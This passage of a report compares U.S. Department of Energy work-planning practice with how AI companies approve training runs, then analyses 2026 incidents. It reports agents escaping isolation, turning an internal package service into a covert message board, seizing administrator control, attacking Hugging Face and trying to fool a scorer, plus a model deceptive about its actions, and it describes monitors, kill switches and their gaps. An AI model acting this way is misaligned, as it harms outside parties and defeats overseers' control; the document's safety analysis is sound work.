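
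### Changes to approved work

A hazard analysis covers only the job the planner described. The U.S. Department of Energy therefore requires workers to stop and reassess the hazards if something unexpected happens or the job has to expand. The department's *Analysis of Integrated Safety Management at the Activity Level* (2013) found that workers did not always understand this requirement.

Two accidents happened after work departed from what was planned. In December 2008, people processing waste at Livermore carried on when the job required steps their plan didn't cover. A sudden rise in pressure damaged the glovebox and threw depleted uranium into the room. In July 2009, a worker at Hanford fell 50 feet from an open hatch while a crew was removing an overhead crane. The investigators found that the contractor had not assessed the extra hazards when the work changed, and that perceived schedule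 pressure had contributed significantly to the poor planning.

Some changes avoided review because of how planners handled the paperwork. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, planners at an Idaho clean-up project substantially changed reusable plans and so avoided the more rigorous planning that the changed work required. At Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, the hazard-analysis software did not allow revisions, so planners typed their changes into the remarks section and left the analysis itself unchanged.

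Radiological work also has limits at which everyone must stop. Staff at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico set these limits well above the levels they expected, to give themselves room to finish the work. A reading could therefore be far higher than anyone had predicted without stopping the job. Staff at Savannah River did the same, and in one case they set the limit on a quantity that nobody could measure until the work was over. An AI developer that sets the alert level for an automatic pause will also be tempted to set it high, because a lower level will interrupt more runs.

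### Missing requirements or poor application?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board based its 2012 report on summaries of eight accident investigations from 2006 to 2010 and 15 site reviews by its own staff from 2008 to 2011. Nearly every contractor had the same weaknesses. Descriptions of work were too broad, hazard analyses were generic, and sites rarely used what they had learned to improve later plans. The Department of Energy's local offices often missed these problems. At the Nevada weapons test site, the local office mainly accompanied the contractor on the contractor's own assessments.

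The board blamed a lack of detailed requirements. The five steps were compulsory, but the department had sent most of its guidance on carrying them out in memoranda, outside its official system of directives. A few years later, some local offices and contractors no longer knew the guidance existed.

The U.S. Department of Energy agreed to investigate. Its 2013 analysis drew on the board's findings, its own assessments and 2,490 reports of safety events at its defence nuclear sites between 2010 and 2012. The department reached a different conclusion, that many of the problems suggested its requirements were poorly applied rather than inadequate.

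This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the analysts, by their own account, did not examine whether the requirements were adequate, and the department was judging its own rules. The most common cause of events it found was management expectations that were not "well-defined, understood or enforced". That covers both unclear requirements and failures to enforce them, so it does not show whether the requirements or their application were at fault.

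The analysts also sorted the same 2,490 events by the cause codes that the sites had chosen and by keywords that headquarters staff had assigned. About half of the events involved work planning according to the cause codes, and about two-thirds did according to the keywords. The two systems use different categories, so the results needn't match exactly, but a difference this large is a reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage.

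A more important limit is that the analysts studied failures. They say plainly that their results don't cover the much larger number of jobs that people completed safely. Without those jobs, nobody can tell whether a feature of the failures was unusual. Suppose a site does 1,000 jobs and 20 go wrong, 12 of them without a specialist's involvement:

| Jobs planned without a specialist | Failure rate without a specialist | Failure rate with a specialist |
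|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 of 600, or 2% | 8 of 400, or 2% |
| 100 | 12 of 100, or 12% | 8 of 900, or 0.9% |

In both cases, 60% of the failed jobs had no specialist. In the first, jobs fail equally often with or without a specialist, but in the second, jobs without one fail about 13 times as often. An AI company that investigates only its incidents will also be unable to tell such cases apart, so it should also examine a random sample of runs that went well.

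The department later included criteria for inspecting work planning in one of its official guides, and it published the 2014 handbook of optional approaches. These steps partly did what the board had wanted. Nobody appears to have compared sites that followed the handbook closely with sites that didn't, so the disagreement about causes remains unresolved.

### When software chooses the experts

The U.S. Department of Energy's 2013 analysis found that planners relied too much on computerised hazard tools and involved too few specialists and workers. The two problems can have the same cause. In Idaho, the planner selected a job's hazards, and the software used that selection to choose specialists for the planning team. If the planner overlooked a hazard, the software left out the specialist most likely to notice it.

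The tools also produced long lists of standard safeguards. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board complained about ladder safety instructions for jobs without a ladder. One analysis at Y-12 was 25 pages long, and the safeguards that mattered were hard to find among the irrelevant ones. The Idaho software could suggest only procedures and protective equipment, not removing the hazard or building a physical barrier, which usually protect people better because they don't depend on anyone's behaviour.

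Software can help if people treat its output as a draft. The U.S. Department of Energy recommended in 2013 that planners start with the software and then analyse the particular job. At Livermore, planners now use a web-based tool together with specialists and the people responsible for the work, and the department's 2022 reviewers praised it. Berkeley Lab, another Californian research laboratory, has an authorised "activity lead" define the work and select its hazards from a library. The library can help the lead remember known hazards, but the lead still has to recognise which ones apply.

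An AI company could avoid the Idaho problem by choosing reviewers according to facts about the run. For example, if the model can execute code, a security engineer would review the plan even if the research team sees no security hazard.

### The reviews of 2019 and 2022

The later reviews give a more favourable picture. Between January 2017 and July 2019, the department's independent assessment office examined six laboratories and judged their programmes mostly effective. Between January 2020 and August 2022, it examined seven sites, three of them research laboratories, and judged their programmes generally effective. The reviewers watched people work as well as reading documents. They recorded 38 issues in the first review and 48 in the second. Leaving aside the few that concerned a contractor's whole programme, they assigned each issue to one of the five steps:

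| Step | 2019 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Define the work | 4 | 3 |
| Analyse the hazards | 10 | 14 |
| Set safeguards | 7 | 10 |
| Work within the safeguards | 11 | 13 |
| Learn from the work | 3 | 3 |

The figures don't show whether sites got better or worse, because the second review covered more sites and more kinds of work. Only Livermore and Argonne, a laboratory near Chicago, appear in both. The counts can also mislead about causes, because the effects of a mistake in the first step, defining the work, may be counted under the second or fourth. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2019 reviewers put only four issues under the first step, yet called poor definitions of work the most significant weakness in research. They found poor definitions at all six laboratories, and these led people to miss hazards or do more than they had permission to do.

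At all six laboratories, reviewers found hazards that people had missed or hadn't analysed well enough, most often chemical and electrical ones. During one visit, a researcher became contaminated while cleaning a piece of equipment, a task the work document did not allow. Even so, most of the work the reviewers watched was safe and within the approved limits.

Event reports are a poor way to compare sites. In the U.S. Department of Energy's 2022 review, one site had filed 101 reports over about two years and linked only two of them to any of the five steps. Another had filed 89 and linked about half to hazard analysis alone. The sites probably classified events differently. A company with more reported incidents may also be better at reporting them. Neither review estimates how complete the reporting was or gives the number of jobs the sites did, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from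 them.

The 2022 reviewers praised Sandia for encouraging staff to look for unlikely events with unacceptable consequences. But they found that at one of the three laboratories they assessed, a focus on such events led people to overlook common laboratory hazards that could still cause unacceptable harm. AI company frameworks, which also concentrate on catastrophes, could have the same effect.

Livermore's history is the most encouraging. In 2010 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff found that the laboratory's plans were vague and that it relied heavily on what workers already knew. By 2017 the laboratory was using lessons from earlier accidents and a laboratory-wide survey to restructure how it planned research. In 2022 the department recommended Livermore as a model for other sites. The laboratory had combined qualified planners, task-by-task analysis, approved analyses of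 common tasks and training records that supervisors could check. This suggests that an organisation can improve a great deal in about ten years, although the reviewers judged the quality of Livermore's planning and did not measure how much safer its workers had become.

### Two views of safety rules

People break rules for different reasons. The electrical worker who was burned at Savannah River ignored a safe practice. Workers at the Nevada site could not follow certain procedures as written, so they departed from them and used their skills to finish the job. Better enforcement might have prevented the burn, but in Nevada it would have stopped the work without fixing the procedures.

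In *Working to rule or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) contrast two views of safety rules from research published since 1986. In the first, experts at the top of an organisation write comprehensive rules that limit what workers may do, and managers try to suppress violations. In the second, workers are experts who make rules locally, and much of their competence is the ability to adapt those rules to different situations.

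The nuclear record gives some support to both written standards and expert judgement. Without a limit on exempt work, managers at Hanford could decide case by case how much to leave unwritten. But the postdoctoral researcher at Los Alamos needed someone to adapt a general document to a particular experiment. A skilled worker may see that a rule doesn't fit a job without knowing what hazard its author had in mind.

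Hale and Borys draw on both views to propose that the people who must follow a rule help to write it and, more importantly, help to keep it up to date. They regularly discuss the rule with their immediate supervisors, who involve technical, safety and legal experts. An organisation that works this way can treat a request for an exception as evidence about the rule. The worker reports that the rule doesn't fit, and experts decide what to do about that job and consider whether to change the rule for everyone. For example, if five teams ask for the same exception in a month, the rule probably needs rewriting.

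The proposal is sensible, but Hale and Borys offer it as a framework that still needs testing in the field. It also depends on workers being willing to speak up. Assessments used in the U.S. Department of Energy's 2013 analysis found workers reluctant to raise concerns, in some cases because they feared reprisals. Managers who punish every departure from a rule are unlikely to hear about the rules that don't work. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied a rule-driven oil and gas organisation in Norway, still see a significant gap in research on how rules relate to everyday routines.

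### What carries over to AI work

None of these reviews compares nuclear work with AI development, so the comparison here is an inference from what the two kinds of work involve.

The written boundary carries over best to AI. A plan for the coding-agent run could name the starting model, the tools, the source of the tasks, the network access and the date by which the run must end. If the research team wants to add a web browser in the third week, change the grader or bring in tasks from a new contractor, it has to stop and ask for another review, like the mechanic with the grinder. Such changes are easier to notice than a mechanic picking up a different tool, because the team can compare the current settings with the approved ones, and software could do this automatically.

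Narrow exemptions can also apply to AI work. A developer could let a qualified engineer repeat an approved evaluation on the same model in an unchanged sandbox without a new analysis. It should not exempt "small experiments" in general, because a short run with an open network connection can do more harm than a long run without one. Approved analyses of standard parts, such as a sandbox or an internal cache, would save time as Livermore's common tasks do, but someone would still have to check how the parts work together.

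The department's reliance on known hazards applies less well to AI. Its planners can look up safe exposure limits for radiation and silica dust, then measure a person's exposure. AI developers have no comparable limits for most of the behaviour that worries them. A library of known AI hazards would be useful, but shorter and less reliable than the one a laboratory uses for chemicals.

A pump also stays the same until someone alters it, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model throughout the run. The model can learn to do things that nobody considered in the analysis, even if the approved settings never change. A developer therefore needs a second kind of trigger, which reopens the analysis if tests during the run show that the model has passed a level the reviewers assumed it would not reach.

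The mechanic also has a personal reason to stop grinding, because he would breathe the contaminated dust. If a coding agent attacks another company, the people harmed are outsiders who cannot stop the run, and the research team loses computing time if it stops early. Giving every researcher the right to stop work is worthwhile, but it will probably achieve less in an AI company than in a nuclear plant, so the automatic pause is more important.

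## Approving single training runs and evaluations at AI companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how an AI company approves single runs. It developed most of the procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company first stopped its frontier models from producing output in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code. Staff then reviewed the research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under new safeguards, while others needed changes first.

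In mid-August OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold. Work involving Astra or models built for cybersecurity had to meet the strictest security requirements, as did all other cyber-related work. Staff gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into the new environments. (Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers intend.)

The isolation requirements are written rules, but people have to judge whether a workload meets them. One rule is that taking over a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an attacker internet access. For the coding-agent run, an engineer would assume that the model controls the internal cache and check whether it could reach the internet from there, then do the same for the grader and the transcript store. An engineer who forgets one of these services could approve a set-up that breaks the rule.

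### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. In August OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It now monitors all frontier RL runs and evaluations, and employees' use of its coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

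If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They still have to interpret the alert, but the default is to pause if they are unsure.

The rule works only if false alarms are fairly rare. Suppose the coding agent makes 100,000 attempts a day and ten involve real misconduct. A monitor that catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest produces about 100 false alerts and nine real ones. If all of these reached the engineer on duty, she would soon expect the next one to be false. The automated investigators can remove many false alarms first, but the developer also needs to measure how many real cases the investigators dismiss.

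### Safety documentation before a run

In guidelines published in September, OpenAI asks developers to submit structured safety documentation before frontier RL training. Its *Safety Systems* page describes these as initial guidelines for technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment.

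For the coding-agent run, the documentation would include what the team found when it checked the tasks and the grader, what went wrong in earlier runs, and the results of alignment tests and worst-case stress tests.

One guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader marks the model down for writing "I could just change the tests", the model may learn to change the tests without writing that down, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss the plan. Anyone can check compliance by looking at what the grader receives.

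The guidelines also ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set "blocking thresholds" for this. Developers use judgement to choose a threshold, then apply it as a rule. If the team chooses 5% and the model's reasoning mentions a test in 12% of safety evaluations, those evaluations can't justify continuing the run, even if the scores are good, because the model may have behaved well only for the test.

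Other parts of the documentation depend almost entirely on judgement. In the AI newsletter article *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists premortems, a record of dissent and an account of the remaining risks among OpenAI's proposals. He calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but worries that they rely on enumerating risks, and doubts that following all of them would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced AI. This is the completeness problem again, since a team can fill in a box for remaining risks without knowing which ones it has failed to imagine.

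A safety case suits a finished system better than a training run, because the model a run will produce doesn't exist yet when the reviewers meet. The argument that a run is safe therefore has to rest mainly on the containment, the monitoring and the conditions for stopping the run.

### Reviewers with a veto

Under the guidelines, several senior managers review the safety documentation, and each can veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists these managers as the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It also reports that the managers responsible for a run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that their performance reviews should reflect this.

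Suppose a plan contains a serious flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

But all three managers read the same document. If it omits the flaw, they will probably all miss it, and three vetoes will be little better than one. The company could make the reviews more independent by having each manager record a decision before hearing the others, and by sending one person to inspect the sandbox instead of reading about it.

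The senior managers who run research also have reasons to want training to go ahead. thezvi would like more people to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff. This could help, because the engineer who built the cache may know more about its weaknesses than the chief scientist. But it would also stop more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good plans, three independent reviewers will block about 14% of them and ten will block about 40%. Fewer sound runs would be stopped if any engineer could demand a second review but only a few people had a veto.

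Making managers answer for incidents should encourage them to prepare carefully, but it may also discourage them from classifying an event as an incident, so the definition matters. thezvi rightly argues that an attempt should count even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If the coding agent tries 50 times to reach the internet and fails each time, the barrier has worked, but any claim in the safety case that the model wouldn't try is false.

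### Enforcing an approval

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that checks whether a research job has permission to use a model. Raj explains that the job obtains a unique ID and sends it with each request to the inference engine, the software that produces the model's output. The engine then checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and it starts refusing requests within 35 seconds of a stop order. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the research program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

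If Control Room fails, the engine refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says this rule already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI also searches continually for models running outside the system. Without that search, a researcher could avoid the approval rule by using an engine that doesn't check IDs.

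Software can check that a job has an approved safety case, but someone has to judge whether the case is good. Raj's article doesn't give the criteria for approval. Since OpenAI still regards full safety cases as an aspiration, the approved document is probably shorter and less rigorous for most jobs, and similar jobs may share one. Sharing would save a lot of work, but it could lead to the same mistake as at Rocky Flats, where workers used a standard plan for a glovebox it didn't fit.

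The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop. In September a reviewer acknowledged an alert about a training run, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The September guidelines recommend an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped this run, because the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A better rule would pause the run unless someone resolves the alert, and Control Room could now enforce it.

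CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, how often the system has stopped jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Outsiders therefore know the maximum delay but not whether staff and monitors use the system when they should.

### Moving to the next stage

OpenAI's November account describes three stages, from research to external deployment. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but does not specify which ones.

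The first move gives a model much more access, even though no customer can use it yet. Employees can let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety case that relies on isolation no longer applies, and the reviewers need evidence about how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity to cause harm.

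A review can also stop a model late in the process. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs. The company had test results to support the decision, but still had to judge how much worse than its predecessor a model could be and still be released.

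The published steps combine rules and judgement as follows:

| Step | Rule or judgement | Status at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep frontier training off the live internet and isolate code written by the model | Rule | In force |
| Link each agentic research job to an approved safety case | Rule for the link, judgement for the approval | In force |
| Hold a premortem and record dissent | Judgement | Guideline |
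| Obtain the agreement of several senior managers | Rule on who must agree, judgement by each manager | Guideline |
| Set blocking thresholds | Judgement when staff set them, rule afterwards | Guideline |
| Monitor frontier RL runs and evaluations | Rule | In force |
| Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false | Rule, with judgement about the alert | In force |
| Pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert | Rule | Guideline |
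| Review safety before the next stage | Judgement | In force |

IT之家 reports that OpenAI had begun using the September guidelines, so some of the steps marked "guideline" may already apply. The company expected to keep changing the guidelines and was still writing a framework to codify them.

### Other companies and the US government

*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares who approves decisions at several companies. In 2025 Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Under Google DeepMind's framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold.

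These arrangements concern models that have reached a dangerous level of capability. They don't specify who may start an ordinary training run or what evidence that person must see. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports set out its argument that the risks from its models are acceptable, but a periodic report can't show that the settings of a particular run match that argument. Both companies may have detailed internal procedures, but outsiders can compare these with OpenAI's only if the companies publish who may start a run, who may refuse and what stops it.

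On 16 October 2026 three US government agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during AI training and evaluation. Developers should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) The reported practices don't specify what level of risk should satisfy those leaders.

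The practices are more specific about restarts. Before agents resume work, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms function. Developers should also have a shutdown policy that covers both monitor failures and misconduct. OpenAI's own rule on network access is stricter. It allows no live internet access during frontier training, while the agencies would let an agent reach approved outside addresses through a monitored gateway.

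Red-teaming also needs approval. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and success would itself be an incident. The agencies advise using AI for red-teaming only where actions outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems, and OpenAI's September guidelines require a safety analysis first.

### A one-page plan for the coding-agent run

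The research team that wants to start on Monday could put its plan on one page. The entries and numbers below are invented, but most of the plan's parts come from the practices described above.

| Part | Entry | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One RL run from a named version of the model, on 40,000 listed tasks. The model may edit files, enter commands and run programs. It has no internet access. The run ends after 28 days. | Rule, because software can compare the settings with the plan |
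| Screening questions | Does the model execute its own code? Yes. Does it share a service with other jobs? Yes, the cache. Could it reach the level that requires the strictest safeguards? Not sure. | Rule: any "yes" or "not sure" requires a full review |
| Hazards | The run exchanges data with outside computers. It rewards the model for altering tests. Separate attempts exchange messages through the cache. | Judgement |
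| Safeguards | A sandbox and a barrier around the cluster, a cache that refuses uploads, original tests restored before scoring, and a live monitor. | Judgement about what is enough |
| Stop conditions | Any outside connection, ten minutes without a working monitor, an urgent alert unresolved after 30 minutes, or altered tests in five of the 1,000 attempts checked each day. | Rule |
| Signatures | The research lead, the head of safety, the chief scientist and the security engineer who tested the isolation. Any of them can refuse. | Judgement |
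| Changes that reopen the review | A new tool, grader, task source or network route, or a score above 60% on the weekly capability test. | Rule |

The team can fill in the scope and answer the screening questions in a few minutes. It answers "not sure" to the third question because nobody knows how capable the model will be in the final week of training. The team assumes that the model may reach any capability level the team cannot rule out, as OpenAI does with its capability thresholds.

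The hazard list takes longer. In the premortem, an engineer might point out that a cache that refuses uploads can still carry messages. One sandbox could request a file whose name contains a message, and another could read the name if the cache displays recent requests. The team could hide each sandbox's requests from the others, or accept only file names from a fixed list. The fixed list is safer but will make some legitimate tasks impossible, so the reviewers have to decide whether the extra safety is worth losing those tasks.

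Before anyone signs the approval, the team needs evidence that the safeguards work. The security engineer tries to reach the internet from inside a sandbox. A colleague gives the grader an attempt in which the tests were altered and checks that it earns no reward. On Saturday night someone sends a false alert without warning the engineer on duty, to see whether the run pauses if she doesn't resolve it.

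The limit of five altered tests comes from a calculation. Suppose the reviewers can tolerate altered tests in 0.1% of attempts, because the grader gives no reward for them, but not in 1%. If staff check 300 random attempts a day and stop the run at the first case, the chance that they catch a rate of 1% is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

But they will also stop the run on 26% of days when the rate is only 0.1%. If they check 1,000 attempts and stop at five cases, they will stop the run on about 97% of days when the rate is 1%, and on fewer than 1% of days when it is at the tolerable 0.1%. Checking more attempts thus makes the rule safer and reduces unnecessary stops.

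The monitor has to check every attempt for outside connections, not just a sample, because a single connection could do serious harm. The run stops at the first one. No formula can determine which hazards need only be kept below a certain rate and which must never happen, so the reviewers have to decide.

After a stop, the same people should sign again before the run resumes. They may decide to roll back to a version saved before the model learned the unwanted behaviour. Under the September guidelines, developers should also trace where else they have used a misaligned model. If the second week's version wrote tasks for another team or graded that team's results, the team has to check those tasks or grades too.

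An evaluation of the trained agent needs its own page. If the developer is testing whether the agent can break into computers, the agent will attack on purpose, so the plan can't make every attack a stop condition. The plan should list the target machines and require the test to stop if the agent sends a command anywhere else. The federal practices suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. A one-hour evaluation like this may need stricter isolation than a month of ordinary training, especially if the developer has switched off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test.

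### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators the access its employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe what each will examine:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
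| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment, of the monitors, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

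METR's work comes closest to checking a single run. Its staff can test saved versions of the model and read the monitoring alerts and records of the model's attempts, and they choose their own priorities within the agreed scope. But they examine a run that OpenAI has already approved, and the published terms give none of the four assessors a vote on whether a run may start. Transluce will see some safety-case documents, and in early 2027 it may also examine how evaluation results affect decisions to release models.

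Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

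OpenAI replies that it is giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. It points out that no standards exist for embedded assessments, and expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally.

The reply is reasonable for questions about the models. Someone checking whether a model altered its tests needs transcripts and saved versions far more than Slack messages. But to learn how managers approved the run, an assessor would need to know whether anyone objected on Friday and dropped the objection after hearing about the schedule. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

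Apollo's publication terms offer some protection. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers can learn that something is missing, though not what it is.

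OpenAI could meet much of the criticism by letting an assessor choose 30 approved runs at random, compare each plan with the actual settings and speak privately to everyone who signed. The assessor could do this without access to every message in the company. If one approval in ten broke the company's procedure, a random sample of 30 runs would include at least one such approval about 96% of the time.

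### What approval costs

OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. In August it paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. After the September incident it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

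OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% extra computing for monitoring applies only to the inference being monitored, and the figure varies a lot between workloads. The cost of a whole run rises by less, because RL also uses computing to adjust the model's parameters. If inference accounts for 70% of the coding-agent run's computing, monitoring adds:

0.7 × 20% = 14%

On the same computers, the 28-day run would take about four days longer.

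Who pays for safety also affects what reviewers will accept. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, complains that OpenAI treats RL training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee no interference with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that working out how to do so is the company's problem. thezvi is more lenient. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI paid for it and could easily afford to, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

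Heelan's condition is very hard to meet literally, since no isolation is perfect, but he is right about the incentives. The developer has to spend the four extra days, while a company whose computers the agent attacks suffers much of the harm and has no vote on the plan. Reviewers who consider only the effects on their own company will therefore approve some runs that they would reject if their company had to pay for all the damage.

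## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about rules and judgement

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had also attacked outside companies. In September another OpenAI model got past its isolation during training, and the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already reported that models often try to cheat on its tests.

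The useful questions for planning are whether anyone had identified this kind of hazard beforehand, whether a written rule covered it, whether staff applied the rule to that run, and what detected the problem.

| Case | Hazard identified beforehand? | Written rule? | Applied to that run? | What caught the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Yes, AISI was measuring it | The tasks set limits | Yes, but the models broke them | AISI's analysis |
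| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes, hence the sandbox | Isolation was the plan | No | People, in a later review |
| OpenAI's July evaluation | Yes, in May and June | Isolation; any rule on when to stop is not disclosed | In part: barriers were in place, but misalignment monitors were off | Hugging Face, then a security monitor and staff at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September training run | Yes | No internet access, and a pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | In part: the isolation had a gap and the pause came late | A monitor, after which people stopped the run |
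| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Pass mark not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tests, then a decision by people |

The first three cases came before OpenAI's new approval rules. The two September cases tested the August rules, but not the link between research jobs and approved safety cases that Raj reported in November.

### Six weeks of warnings

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages. Four days later another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then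 an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.

Someone at OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of hazard more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI had a second chance to act on 27 June, when a security monitor detected suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board and trying to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

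This is the clearest failure of judgement in the record. The monitor had worked and the responders had found the source, so they had enough information. A written rule to stop any evaluation in which supposedly isolated agents communicate would have ended this one two weeks before the breach. It would also stop some harmless runs, because agents sometimes leave notes in shared systems just as a memory aid. OpenAI's report gives no estimate of how many. OpenAI has since begun to write severity-based triggers of this kind and to decide who may pause the work.

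On 4 July the package service crashed under heavy use by the agents. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

The repair blocked the routes the agents had used, but it didn't change their tendency to look for new ones. Some of these agents had been trained while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. An STPA team would have examined the restart as a separate decision and asked what staff needed to know before making it.

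Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Tasks that nobody could solve

The July evaluation also contained a hazard that a simple check could have found. Its creators had warned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models never solved 198 of them. Those 198 were only 22% of the tasks but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

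(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) = 47

An unsolved task thus came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the message board. This is unsurprising, since an agent that can't solve its task and doesn't give up will eventually try something else.

A rule against unsolved tasks would be too strict, because an evaluation needs some tasks that today's models can't do. But a planner could have required a shorter time limit for the suspect tasks, or someone to watch the agents working on them. This case also shows the need for both written rules and expertise. A checklist can include a question about whether every task has a known solution, but someone had to realise that impossible tasks make models misbehave before anyone would add that question.

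OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is a strong reason to give an evaluation its own plan, with a replacement for each safeguard the planner removes.

### Who noticed the attack

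OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to want to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

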